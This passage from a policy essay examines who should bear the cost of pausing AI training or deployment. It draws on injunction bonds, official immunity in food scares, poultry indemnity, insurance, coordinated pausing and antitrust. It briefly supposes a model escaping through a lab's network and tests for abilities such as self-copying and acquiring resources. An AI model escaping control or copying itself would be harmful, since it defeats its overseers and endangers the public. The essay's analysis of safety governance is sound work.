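Automatic restarts are also a poor fit for AI systems. Exchanges can safely reopen after 15 minutes because the worst likely outcome is that prices fall and trading stops again. If a model really has found a way to escape, restarting it could give it another chance to do so. A lab should set a deadline for deciding whether to resume the run, but it should not let the run resume merely because time has passed.

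A market-wide halt also stops every exchange at once, so none loses business to a rival by obeying the rule. But when only one lab pauses, its rivals can keep training.

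## Who pays when an official order to stop proves mistaken?

A company that wants someone else's machines switched off has to persuade a judge to order it. If the danger is urgent, the judge may grant the order, called an injunction, before anyone has properly tested the evidence. If the order turns out to be mistaken, courts usually make a private applicant pay for the damage, but they exempt governments from most of the rules that require this.

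### Asking a court to stop someone else

In American federal courts, Rule 65(c) of the civil procedure rules requires anyone seeking a temporary injunction to put up security, usually a bond, "in an amount that the court considers proper". If the injunction proves wrongful, the other side can claim its losses, but normally only up to the amount of the bond. Judges often set a small or nominal sum for a poor applicant or a group defending a public interest, such as clean water.

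English courts normally ask the applicant for an undertaking in damages, a promise to pay for the other side's loss if the court later decides that the applicant should. The amount is unlimited unless the judge caps it. In Germany, the applicant can be liable without making any promise. Under section 945 of the Code of Civil Procedure, an applicant whose order was unjustified from the start must compensate the other side for its losses, even if the applicant acted carefully and honestly. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar Finnish rule in a dispute over a patented HIV drug.

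Suppose Pellow, an invented software company, finds that something has been probing its servers. It thinks there is a one in five chance that the probing comes from Carrow's model, and a real attack would cost Pellow $5 million. Pellow could ask a court to halt Carrow's training for 30 days, which would cost Carrow $1 million a day, or $30 million in total.

| Rule | Most that Pellow could owe | Expected cost of asking |
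|---|---|---|
| **United States, with a $500,000 bond** | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| **England, with an unlimited undertaking** | $30 million | $24 million |
| **Germany** | $30 million | $24 million |

A halt is worth $1 million to Pellow on average, so it would go to court in the United States but not in England or Germany. But if an escape would also cost other people $2 billion, the halt is worth about $400 million to everyone together, and a court ought to hear about it. Full liability deters Pellow, as a penalty deters the engineer, because other people get most of the benefit when the alarm is right.

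Pellow might not have $30 million anyway. An English judge who doubts that an applicant could honour its undertaking may refuse the injunction, so the rule favours applicants with money. Judges can accept a limited undertaking or none at all, and in some environmental cases they must consider whether requiring the usual undertaking would make the claim too expensive to pursue.

If the bond is low, however, one of Carrow's rivals might consider $500,000 a good price for keeping Carrow idle for a month, although the rival would still have to convince a judge that it had a real case. A sensible judge would require far more security from a competitor than from a victim.

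Public authorities are the applicants best able to pay for a mistaken order, but they usually don't have to. Rule 65(c) exempts the US government from giving any security, and English courts don't usually require a public authority that is enforcing the law to promise to cover losses. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the financial regulator did not have to make that promise to banks and other third parties when it froze a suspected fraudster's assets. A private claimant sues for its own benefit, whereas a regulator has a duty to act and might do so less often if every freeze put its budget at risk.

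### A reactor, a cucumber and a tomato

Governments can also stop a business without going to court. Three cases from before the AI disputes give an idea of who pays when they do.

| | Who lost | Amount | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German reactors, 2011** | RWE, an electricity company | €235 million claimed | Nothing for the three-month shutdown |
| **Spanish cucumbers, 2011** | Vegetable growers | About €200 million a week, by Spanish exporters' estimate | About €71 million in EU aid for Spain |
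| **American tomatoes, 2008** | Seaside Farm, among others | $15,036,293.95 claimed | Nothing |

After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the German government decided to take the country's oldest reactors offline for three months while experts reviewed their safety. The state of Hesse ordered RWE to keep both reactors at Biblis shut. In 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court ruled that the order was unlawful because officials had not given RWE a hearing or established the kind of danger that the Atomic Energy Act requires for a shutdown.

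RWE did not obtain damages through that ruling. The company sued Hesse and the federal government for €235 million, then dropped the claim as part of a wider settlement over the cost of nuclear waste. Two other utilities, E.ON and EnBW, had already lost claims of about €380 million and €261 million in the lower courts because they had not challenged the orders in 2011. German law generally denies damages to someone who could have averted the loss by going to court in time. Under a similar rule, a company that obeys an order first and then negotiates, as Anthropic did in June 2026, would risk losing its claim.

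Parliament meanwhile made the closures permanent. In 2021 the German government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion, including €880 million for RWE, after the Constitutional Court found fault with the phase-out law. The money covered electricity they could no longer sell and wasted investments, not the original three-month closure. RWE received much more for the permanent loss in its property's value than for the unlawful temporary order.

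In the cucumber case, officials were wrong about the facts. On May 26, 2011, during an outbreak of *E. coli* that eventually killed more than 50 people, Hamburg's health minister announced that the city had found the bacteria on cucumbers from Spain. Five days later, tests showed that the cucumbers carried a different strain. Investigators traced the outbreak to sprouts from a farm in northern Germany.

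The EU paid €227 million to growers of cucumbers, tomatoes and similar vegetables across Europe. Spain's share would have covered about two and a half days of losses at the rate exporters claimed, which may be exaggerated, but the money arrived quickly and nobody had to prove that an official had been careless. Frunet, a Spanish exporter that sued Hamburg for about €2.3 million, waited until 2015 for a court to hold the city liable in principle, and how much it finally received is unclear. Hamburg maintained that it had been right to warn people, because the cucumbers did carry a dangerous kind of *E. coli*.

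### How the tomato growers lost

The American case produced the fullest defence of official immunity. In May 2008 people in New Mexico and Texas began falling ill with a rare strain of salmonella, and interviews with patients pointed strongly to raw tomatoes. By June 6 there were 145 known cases in 16 states. The next day the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned consumers nationwide not to eat certain types of raw tomato. About a month later, investigators traced the outbreak to peppers from Mexico.

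Seaside, which grows tomatoes on an island in South Carolina, had harvested its crop while the warning was in effect. The FDA had listed South Carolina among the places whose tomatoes were not associated with the outbreak, but journalists and FDA officials left this out of their public statements. Seaside sued for negligence, arguing that the agency had acted on weak evidence, had not tested any tomatoes before issuing the warning and had played down signs that pointed to Mexico.

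American law lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, except over a "discretionary function", a decision that involves judgement about public policy. In *Seaside Farm, Inc. v. United States of America*, Wilkinson (2016) held for a unanimous federal appeals court that the timing and content of a food warning are typical discretionary functions. The exception applies even if officials abuse their discretion, so the court never had to decide whether the FDA had been negligent. To avoid the exception, Seaside had to find a rule that required the agency to do something specific, such as test tomatoes, but it found none in three years of litigation and more than 25,000 pages of government documents.

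Other growers had argued instead that the warning had taken their property and the Constitution therefore entitled them to compensation, but this argument also failed. According to *Seeing Red* (2016), a court reasoned that the FDA had only provided information and had not prohibited anyone from selling tomatoes. In a petition to the Supreme Court, Seaside Farms (2017) argued that even if the decision to warn was protected, failing to carry it out reasonably should not be. The appeals court's ruling still stands.

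In both food scares, officials warned about the wrong food and missed the contaminated one. While shoppers avoided tomatoes, the peppers stayed on sale, and known infections had reached 1,220 by the time the FDA withdrew its tomato warning. A lab or government that stops the wrong AI model could likewise leave the dangerous one running.

### Should officials be immune?

Officials in an outbreak have to act before the evidence is complete. If the FDA had to pay every grower harmed by a mistaken warning, it might wait for a positive test while more people fell ill, without being liable for those infections. Wilkinson also rejects Seaside's claim that the FDA's emergency manuals created binding duties. If each manual gave plaintiffs new grounds to sue, agencies would have a reason to write fewer of them. AI labs have a similar reason to keep their safety promises vague.

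Whether compensation for a mistaken pause would make officials hesitate to order one depends on who pays. The US government normally pays damages from a central Treasury fund, and an official may dread depositions and headlines more than a payment that someone else makes. Compensation therefore probably wouldn't make officials much slower to act or much more careful, so the case for it rests mostly on fairness.

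The case for public compensation is quite strong. Seaside lost $15 million because of a warning meant to protect the whole country. Split among about 300 million Americans, that loss would have been five cents each. The US Supreme Court has long said that the constitutional right to compensation exists partly to stop the government from making a few people bear a burden that the public should share. *Tomato Growers Lose Millions Thanks to False FDA Warning*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, complains that the agency faced no consequences for its mistake.

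Complete immunity also protects carelessness that has nothing to do with speed. The FDA could have told reporters that South Carolina's tomatoes were safe without delaying the warning. Seaside's distinction between deciding to warn and carrying out the warning badly resembles the one that made Nasdaq answerable for its software but not for its decisions during the Facebook launch. Applying Seaside's distinction would leave officials free to act quickly while still giving them a reason to avoid easily preventable mistakes.

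The EU avoided the problem by paying growers without assigning blame. The drawback is that governments decide such payments case by case, and a small company that builds its product on somebody else's AI model has far less political influence than Europe's vegetable growers.

### What Brussels can order

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission explicit powers over general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

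The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requiring anything. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. Anthropic had 90 minutes in June, according to its own side. National authorities can also pull individual AI products from the market, but must lift the measure if the Commission later finds it unjustified.

The Act gives a developer no compensation for a mistaken withdrawal. The company could sue under the EU treaties, but it would have to prove a "sufficiently serious" breach of the law, which is more than an error of judgement, and show that the breach directly caused its losses. Schneider Electric, a French manufacturer, tried this after the Commission blocked its merger with Legrand in 2001 and a court annulled the decision. The judges agreed that the Commission had seriously breached Schneider's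 right to answer a key objection. Schneider had claimed €1.66 billion but received €50,000, because the judges decided that most of the loss had not resulted from the breach.

### Suing over an order like June's

A company hurt by an American order like the one of June 12 has several possible claims, but none is promising. Sobhan reported that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose its restrictions on Anthropic, so the question of who pays may well come up again.

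| Claim | What a winner could get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **The order was unlawful** | An end to the order, but no damages | Export-control law exempts the department from most ordinary court review |
| **Officials were negligent** | Damages | Immunity for discretionary decisions |
| **The government took property** | Fair compensation | The loss was temporary, and the business depends on permission to export |
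| **Legal costs** | Lawyers' fees | Only for those who win, and generally only for small organisations |

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June, chose the first of these. Winning would have restored its access to the models but not the business it had lost in the meantime. It dropped the case once access returned, so it couldn't count as the winner and claim its legal costs.

A negligence claim would probably fail, as Seaside's did, because deciding whether a jailbreak threatens national security takes at least as much judgement as deciding whether to warn people about tomatoes. The law also bars claims that the government interfered with a contract, which would be a further obstacle for customers. The government raised this defence against Seaside too, but the court didn't need to rule on it.

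A property claim is stronger in one respect than the tomato growers' was, because Commerce issued a binding order backed by penalties rather than just a warning. But Anthropic kept its models, went on selling the older ones and had the new ones back within weeks. American courts are also reluctant to find that the government has taken property when it withdraws permission to trade in something sensitive. In 1993 a federal appeals court refused compensation to a company that had lost its permits to import assault rifles, because its expected sales had always depended on those permits.

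Courts generally award compensation for a taking only when officials acted within their authority. A company may therefore weaken its claim for payment if it argues, as *Harvard Law Review* suggested, that the law never authorised this kind of order.

Customers have an even weaker claim to compensation. During the First World War, the US government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, so a company called Omnia lost the cheap steel it had contracted to buy. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, and therefore owed Omnia nothing. A customer who had paid for a year of Fable 5 would be in much the same position.

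### Amodei's proposals

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model fails high safety standards. The power would cover four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Axios noted at the time, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, that this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

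Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Companies would have to publish risk assessments and pay attention to an outside evaluator's opinion of them. An agency could seek fines, block new releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model that people already use. The framework offers lawmakers several ways to keep that power in check:

- The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger.
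- It would have to ask a court for any remedy. In an emergency it might issue a provisional order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
- It would have to treat models of similar ability alike, and a developer could get a fast review by a judge.

These checks would make mistaken orders rarer and shorter, but they wouldn't compensate anyone for the losses. If a provisional order stopped a product that earns $10 million a day, and the order lapsed after 14 days, the developer would still lose $140 million, and its customers would have losses of their own.

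In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a judge could suspend a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk above the thresholds in California's SB 53 (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The Commerce Department would have to ask for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Under such a law, officials probably could not have shut down Fable 5 with a letter on a Friday afternoon, although much would depend on how the bill interacted with export controls.

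Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill makes it too hard to stop a dangerous model. The judge would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public (C in the earlier formula). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running (L). Anthropic has since promised to revise the draft's limits on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

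Amodei's November essay went further and proposed letting the government block training and internal use as well as releases, through a "well-defined administrative process" that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Under that proposal, officials could have stopped Carrow's run themselves if they had suspected that the model was escaping.

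The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July, would let the government stop the deployment of risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give the government a similar power and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The draft's text had not been published by mid-September.

Neither Anthropic's framework nor Amodei's June essay includes compensation for a mistaken order, and reports on the three bills don't mention any. Courts wouldn't automatically award it either. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would ask a federal judge for something very like an injunction, and Rule 65(c) exempts the government from posting a bond. Congress would have to write a right to payment into the law.

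In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey the new rules. He doesn't suggest similar liability for officials who stop a model without taking reasonable care.

A right to compensation after a false alarm might protect developers better than a strict standard for issuing orders. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of doing $3 billion of harm next month, and suspending it for that month would cost its developer and users $100 million. The suspension is worthwhile because it avoids $300 million of expected harm. But there is a nine in ten chance that it will prove unnecessary, and a judge who has to consider the developer's loss may refuse to order it. If the government had to repay the $100 million after a false alarm, its expected bill would be $90 million. The judge could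 then order the suspension without making the developer and its users pay for everyone else's safety.

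## Can the cost of a pause be shared?

American poultry farmers have something like the right to repayment that AI developers lack. When bird flu breaks out, officials can order a farmer to destroy a whole flock, and the government pays for the birds whether or not they were sick. An insurer could in principle compensate an AI lab for a pause in the same way. A third option is to make every lab wait, which would make a pause less costly.

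### Why governments pay for healthy birds

The US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) pays owners when it requires them to destroy animals because of bird flu, foot-and-mouth disease or another serious infection. According to APHIS's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024), the owner gets the animals' fair market value when they are destroyed, even for animals that were only exposed to the disease. Some of those would never have fallen ill, but destroying them protects other people's flocks, and without the payment one farmer would bear the whole cost of that protection.

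Payment also reduces what a farmer loses by being honest. Suppose a farmer with 50,000 turkeys, worth $20 each, learns that a worker has come straight from an infected farm. The birds look healthy, and the farmer could sell them this week for $1 million. Reporting the worker's visit would cost the farmer that $1 million if the government destroyed the birds without paying, but only the income lost while the barns stand empty if it paid for them. Delay also costs the farmer money, because bird flu kills quickly and a dead bird has no market value. If the flock is infected and 5,000 birds die each day, waiting three days costs the farmer $300,000 in lost payment.

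That theory is plausible, but it is hard to find good measurements of how much sooner farmers report when they expect to be paid.

The payment also has to benefit the person most likely to notice a problem. Many American farmers raise birds that belong to a larger company. APHIS's *Conditions for Payment of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Indemnity Claims* (2018) confirmed a formula for splitting the payment between the owner and the contractor who raises the birds. If the owner got everything, the contractor would have little reason to report a sick bird. Similarly, a payment to Carrow would do nothing for the engineer unless Carrow also promised not to punish her.

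### How payment can weaken precautions

Suppose the same farmer could spend $40,000 a year to keep wild birds out of the barns, which would cut the yearly chance of infection from 10% to 5%. An infection costs $1 million in birds and $300,000 in lost production. Without government payments, the precaution saves the farmer $65,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying. If the government pays for the birds, the precaution saves the farmer only $15,000 a year, and the farmer has no financial reason to buy it.

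APHIS has tried to solve this problem by attaching conditions to the payment, and has tightened them after each large outbreak.

| Period | What a large poultry farm needed to qualify |
|---|---|
| **2014–15 outbreak** | No biosecurity plan at first |
| **From 2016** | A statement that it had a biosecurity plan and was following it |
| **From 2018** | An audit of the plan and its paperwork at least every two years |
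| **From December 31, 2024** | For farms already infected in the same outbreak or close to an infected farm, an inspection before new birds arrive |

The 2014–15 bird flu outbreak cost the government nearly $1 billion, including $200 million in indemnity. The next outbreak began in 2022 and had cost more than $1.4 billion by November 2024, including $1.25 billion in indemnity and compensation. About $227 million in indemnity went to farms that had been infected more than once. The disease had infected 67 commercial farms at least twice, and 19 of them three or more times.

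APHIS concluded that a paper audit could not show whether a farm was following its plan. Inspectors now visit previously infected farms in person and normally inspect farms near an outbreak by video. A previously infected farm must also pass a video inspection every six months until its state is free of the disease. APHIS pays nothing for birds that a farmer moves into the zone immediately around an infected farm if they catch the disease there while restrictions are in force or within 14 days after officials lift them.

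Repeated infections don't prove that farmers were careless. Wild birds were the main source of the disease in this outbreak, and a farm beside a wetland may be infected twice through bad luck. APHIS also reports that no previously infected farm that volunteered for an audit caught bird flu again within 180 days of the audit and restocking. This result is encouraging, but farmers who volunteer for an audit are probably more careful than the rest.

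A fund for AI pauses could set similar conditions. It might pay a lab only if inspectors had checked that its list of servers was accurate, its logs were complete and someone was on call at night. Such an inspection might have caught Carrow's incorrect label and prevented the false alarm. Losses from a pause would be harder to value than turkeys, which have a market price. Carrow could document $9 million of idle chips, but it could claim almost any sum for its lost lead. The fund would probably have to cover only costs that an accountant could verify.

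### Would an insurer pay?

Business-interruption insurance normally replaces income lost after physical damage, such as a fire. During the Covid-19 pandemic, most American courts rejected claims from businesses that had closed without damage to their property. Britain's Supreme Court was more favourable to policyholders in 2021, but only because many of the policies before it had separate clauses covering disease or official closures. Carrow's chips were undamaged, so an ordinary policy would probably pay nothing for the nine days. Some cyber policies cover a company that shuts down its systems to contain an attack, but Carrow would have to persuade its insurer that a model probing the company's own network counted as an attack.

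Product-recall insurance typically pays to notify customers and to collect and destroy the goods, and sometimes replaces lost profits. It generally requires evidence that the product has injured someone or damaged property, or is likely to, so a company that withdraws a product merely to be safe may get nothing. Insurers also designed many of these policies for hazards like contaminated food, which are very different from a jailbreak that might help a hacker.

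No insurer appears to advertise a policy that pays an AI lab for a precautionary halt. Insurers have been more concerned with limiting what they owe when AI causes harm. In 2025 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders hadn't checked. Many other policies still didn't mention AI, and *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

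Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now state explicitly that their commercial policies cover AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla introduced a policy at Lloyd's of London for businesses sued because an AI tool performed badly. These policies help a company that has let something go wrong, but they don't help one that paused its system in time to prevent harm.

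That imbalance could make a lab slower to stop. In an earlier example, Carrow bore $10 million of the cost of a false alarm and $200 million of the cost of a missed one, which gave it a stopping threshold of about 5%. If a liability policy covered $150 million of the cost of a missed alarm, Carrow would bear only $50 million and its threshold would rise to 10/60, or about 17%. If the policy also covered $7.5 million of the cost of a false alarm, the threshold would return to 2.5/52.5, or about 5%. So an insurer that covers harm from AI should want to cover some of the cost of pausing to prevent it.

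An insurer has more reason to pay for a pause when it would otherwise have to pay larger claims. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without proof of negligence, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful. If fewer claims succeed, an insurer saves less by paying for a pause.

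The usual policy terms would also need changing. Business-interruption insurance commonly pays nothing for the first hours or days. With a two-day waiting period, an insurer would pay $7 million of Carrow's $9 million loss and leave Carrow with $2 million. Carrow would have lost the same $2 million if the investigators had finished in two days, so it would have had no financial reason to hurry. A better policy would pay for the first two days and nothing afterwards. Carrow could then stop immediately without worrying about the cost, but a week of unnecessary paperwork would cost it $7 million. To discourage needless stops, the insurer could raise the premium after several claims.

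### If every lab has to pause

Part of what a lab loses by pausing goes to its competitors. Suppose a month's pause costs a lab $30 million in idle machines and another $60 million because customers switch to competitors. If the competitors have to pause too, customers gain nothing by switching, and the lab loses only $30 million. If a missed alarm would cost the lab $900 million, its stopping threshold would fall from about 9% to about 3%.

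In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for developers to share the cost of a pause, called coordinated pausing. Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, explained it in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023). Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and acquiring resources. If one company's model failed, all the companies would pause, because the others' models might soon be able to do the same things. An open letter in March 2023 had called for a single pause of six months. Alaga and Schuett's pauses could happen many times, but only after a failed test, and would have no fixed length.

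Schuett did not want the scheme to stay purely voluntary. Governments could eventually require it, and in the meantime several developers could hire the same outside auditor and agree in their contracts to pause when the auditor found a dangerous ability. He thought the biggest obstacle was the quality of the tests. Only a few dozen people could run them at the time, and the tests did not cover every ability that worried researchers.

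A faulty test does more damage under this scheme because it stops every lab. In the example above, a lab that pauses alone wastes $30 million of computing, while the $60 million mostly moves to other companies. If four labs of the same size all stop, they waste $120 million. That may be worth spending when the danger comes from an ability that all four models are about to acquire. Stopping every lab would have made no sense at Carrow, where the supposed danger was one model's escape through one network. A struggling lab might also welcome a false alarm that stopped the leader, so someone with no stake in which lab leads would have to run the tests.

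### A wait after every new model

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes a waiting period that doesn't depend on an alarm. In a passage Lifland quotes, he suggests that for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a much more capable new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". A government agency could extend this period substantially. The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from building ever stronger successors faster than people can check them.

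The machines wouldn't have to stand idle, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. The proposal as quoted also does not forbid the company from selling the new model during the wait. Since the wait happens every time, nobody has to argue for it or take the blame if the model turns out to be safe. An engineer who noticed something odd on day 20 of a 60-day wait could spend nine days investigating without delaying anyone. But the wait begins only after training, so it would not have helped with Carrow's alarm.

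Waiting after each new model would also delay AI progress surprisingly little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait after each model would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. Research would continue during each wait with a model only slightly behind the new one. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates come from forecasting models built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. People who want AI to slow down will welcome the delay, but patients may have to wait longer for treatments that AI might help to find.

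Most of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its competitors do, but it will try a shorter wait regardless. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland calls this "non-negligible". He estimates that a 14-day wait applied to every model would hold back dangerous abilities by weeks, while Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, if it happens only once, will hold them back by just two or three days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the offer. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei proposes to slow down to about 85.

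### May rivals agree to slow down?

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to compete less, and good intentions are not a defence. Schuett thought in 2023 that a binding agreement between labs to pause was "probably just illegal", but that a version with a shared auditor might be less of a problem.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down together, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers point to September 12, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. They argue that a joint slowdown would give paying customers less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, which is the kind of pause that costs a lab the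 most.

The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Specialists in competition law are wary too. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them whether labs need special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the authorities, such as a letter stating in advance whether officials would challenge a particular plan. One cited a Supreme Court case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to unsafe work. The court refused to weigh safety against competition. Another recalled industries that had used safety as a cover for standards that restricted competition.

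Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. A pause imposed by Congress would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with one another.

### Newcomers and foreign rivals

A legal wait could still protect the companies that are already ahead. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption from competition law. Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, thinks they want barriers against new competitors. Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic,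 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

This criticism is more convincing for some parts of the plan than for others. Audits and resident evaluators take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's. But the wait applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, which usually come from the leaders. If the law measured capability against the best existing model, a newcomer that was still catching up would not have to wait. Coordinated pausing protects the leaders more, because it can also stop companies whose models are too weak to be dangerous.

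Foreign labs would not have to obey an American law. If American companies were six months ahead of China and a wait delayed them by four, their lead would shrink to two months. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei's answer, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That answer is easier to accept for one wait of 60 days than for a series of waits that an agency can lengthen.

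### Comparing the options

| Arrangement | Who pays | Effect on alarm-raisers | Effect on the lab's care | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public payment without conditions** | Taxpayers | Less pressure from the employer to keep quiet | Weakens it | Pays for avoidable false alarms |
| **Public payment after inspections** | Taxpayers, and the lab if it fails | The same, if the lab passes | Can strengthen it | Inspectors have to know what good practice is |
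| **Insurance** | All policyholders, through premiums | Some relief, if the policy covers precautionary stops | Depends on the premium and conditions | No such policy seems to be on sale |
| **Coordinated pausing** | Every lab, and its customers | Less blame for losing ground to rivals, but more people to annoy | Weakens it if rivals share the cost of a lab's mistakes | One bad test stops everyone |
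| **Compulsory wait after each new model** | Every leading lab, and people who would benefit from faster progress | Time to investigate without asking for a pause | Little change, unless the lab has to use the time for checks | Doesn't help during training or bind foreign rivals |

A government could combine a compulsory wait with payments for emergency stops during training, when the wait offers no protection. It would then have to decide whether customers should get a share. The hospital group at Carrow loses money when the AI system is paused but doesn't own it, much like a contractor who raises somebody else's turkeys and loses income when the flock is destroyed. Under the poultry rules, the contractor gets part of the payment directly and doesn't have to rely on the owner to share it.
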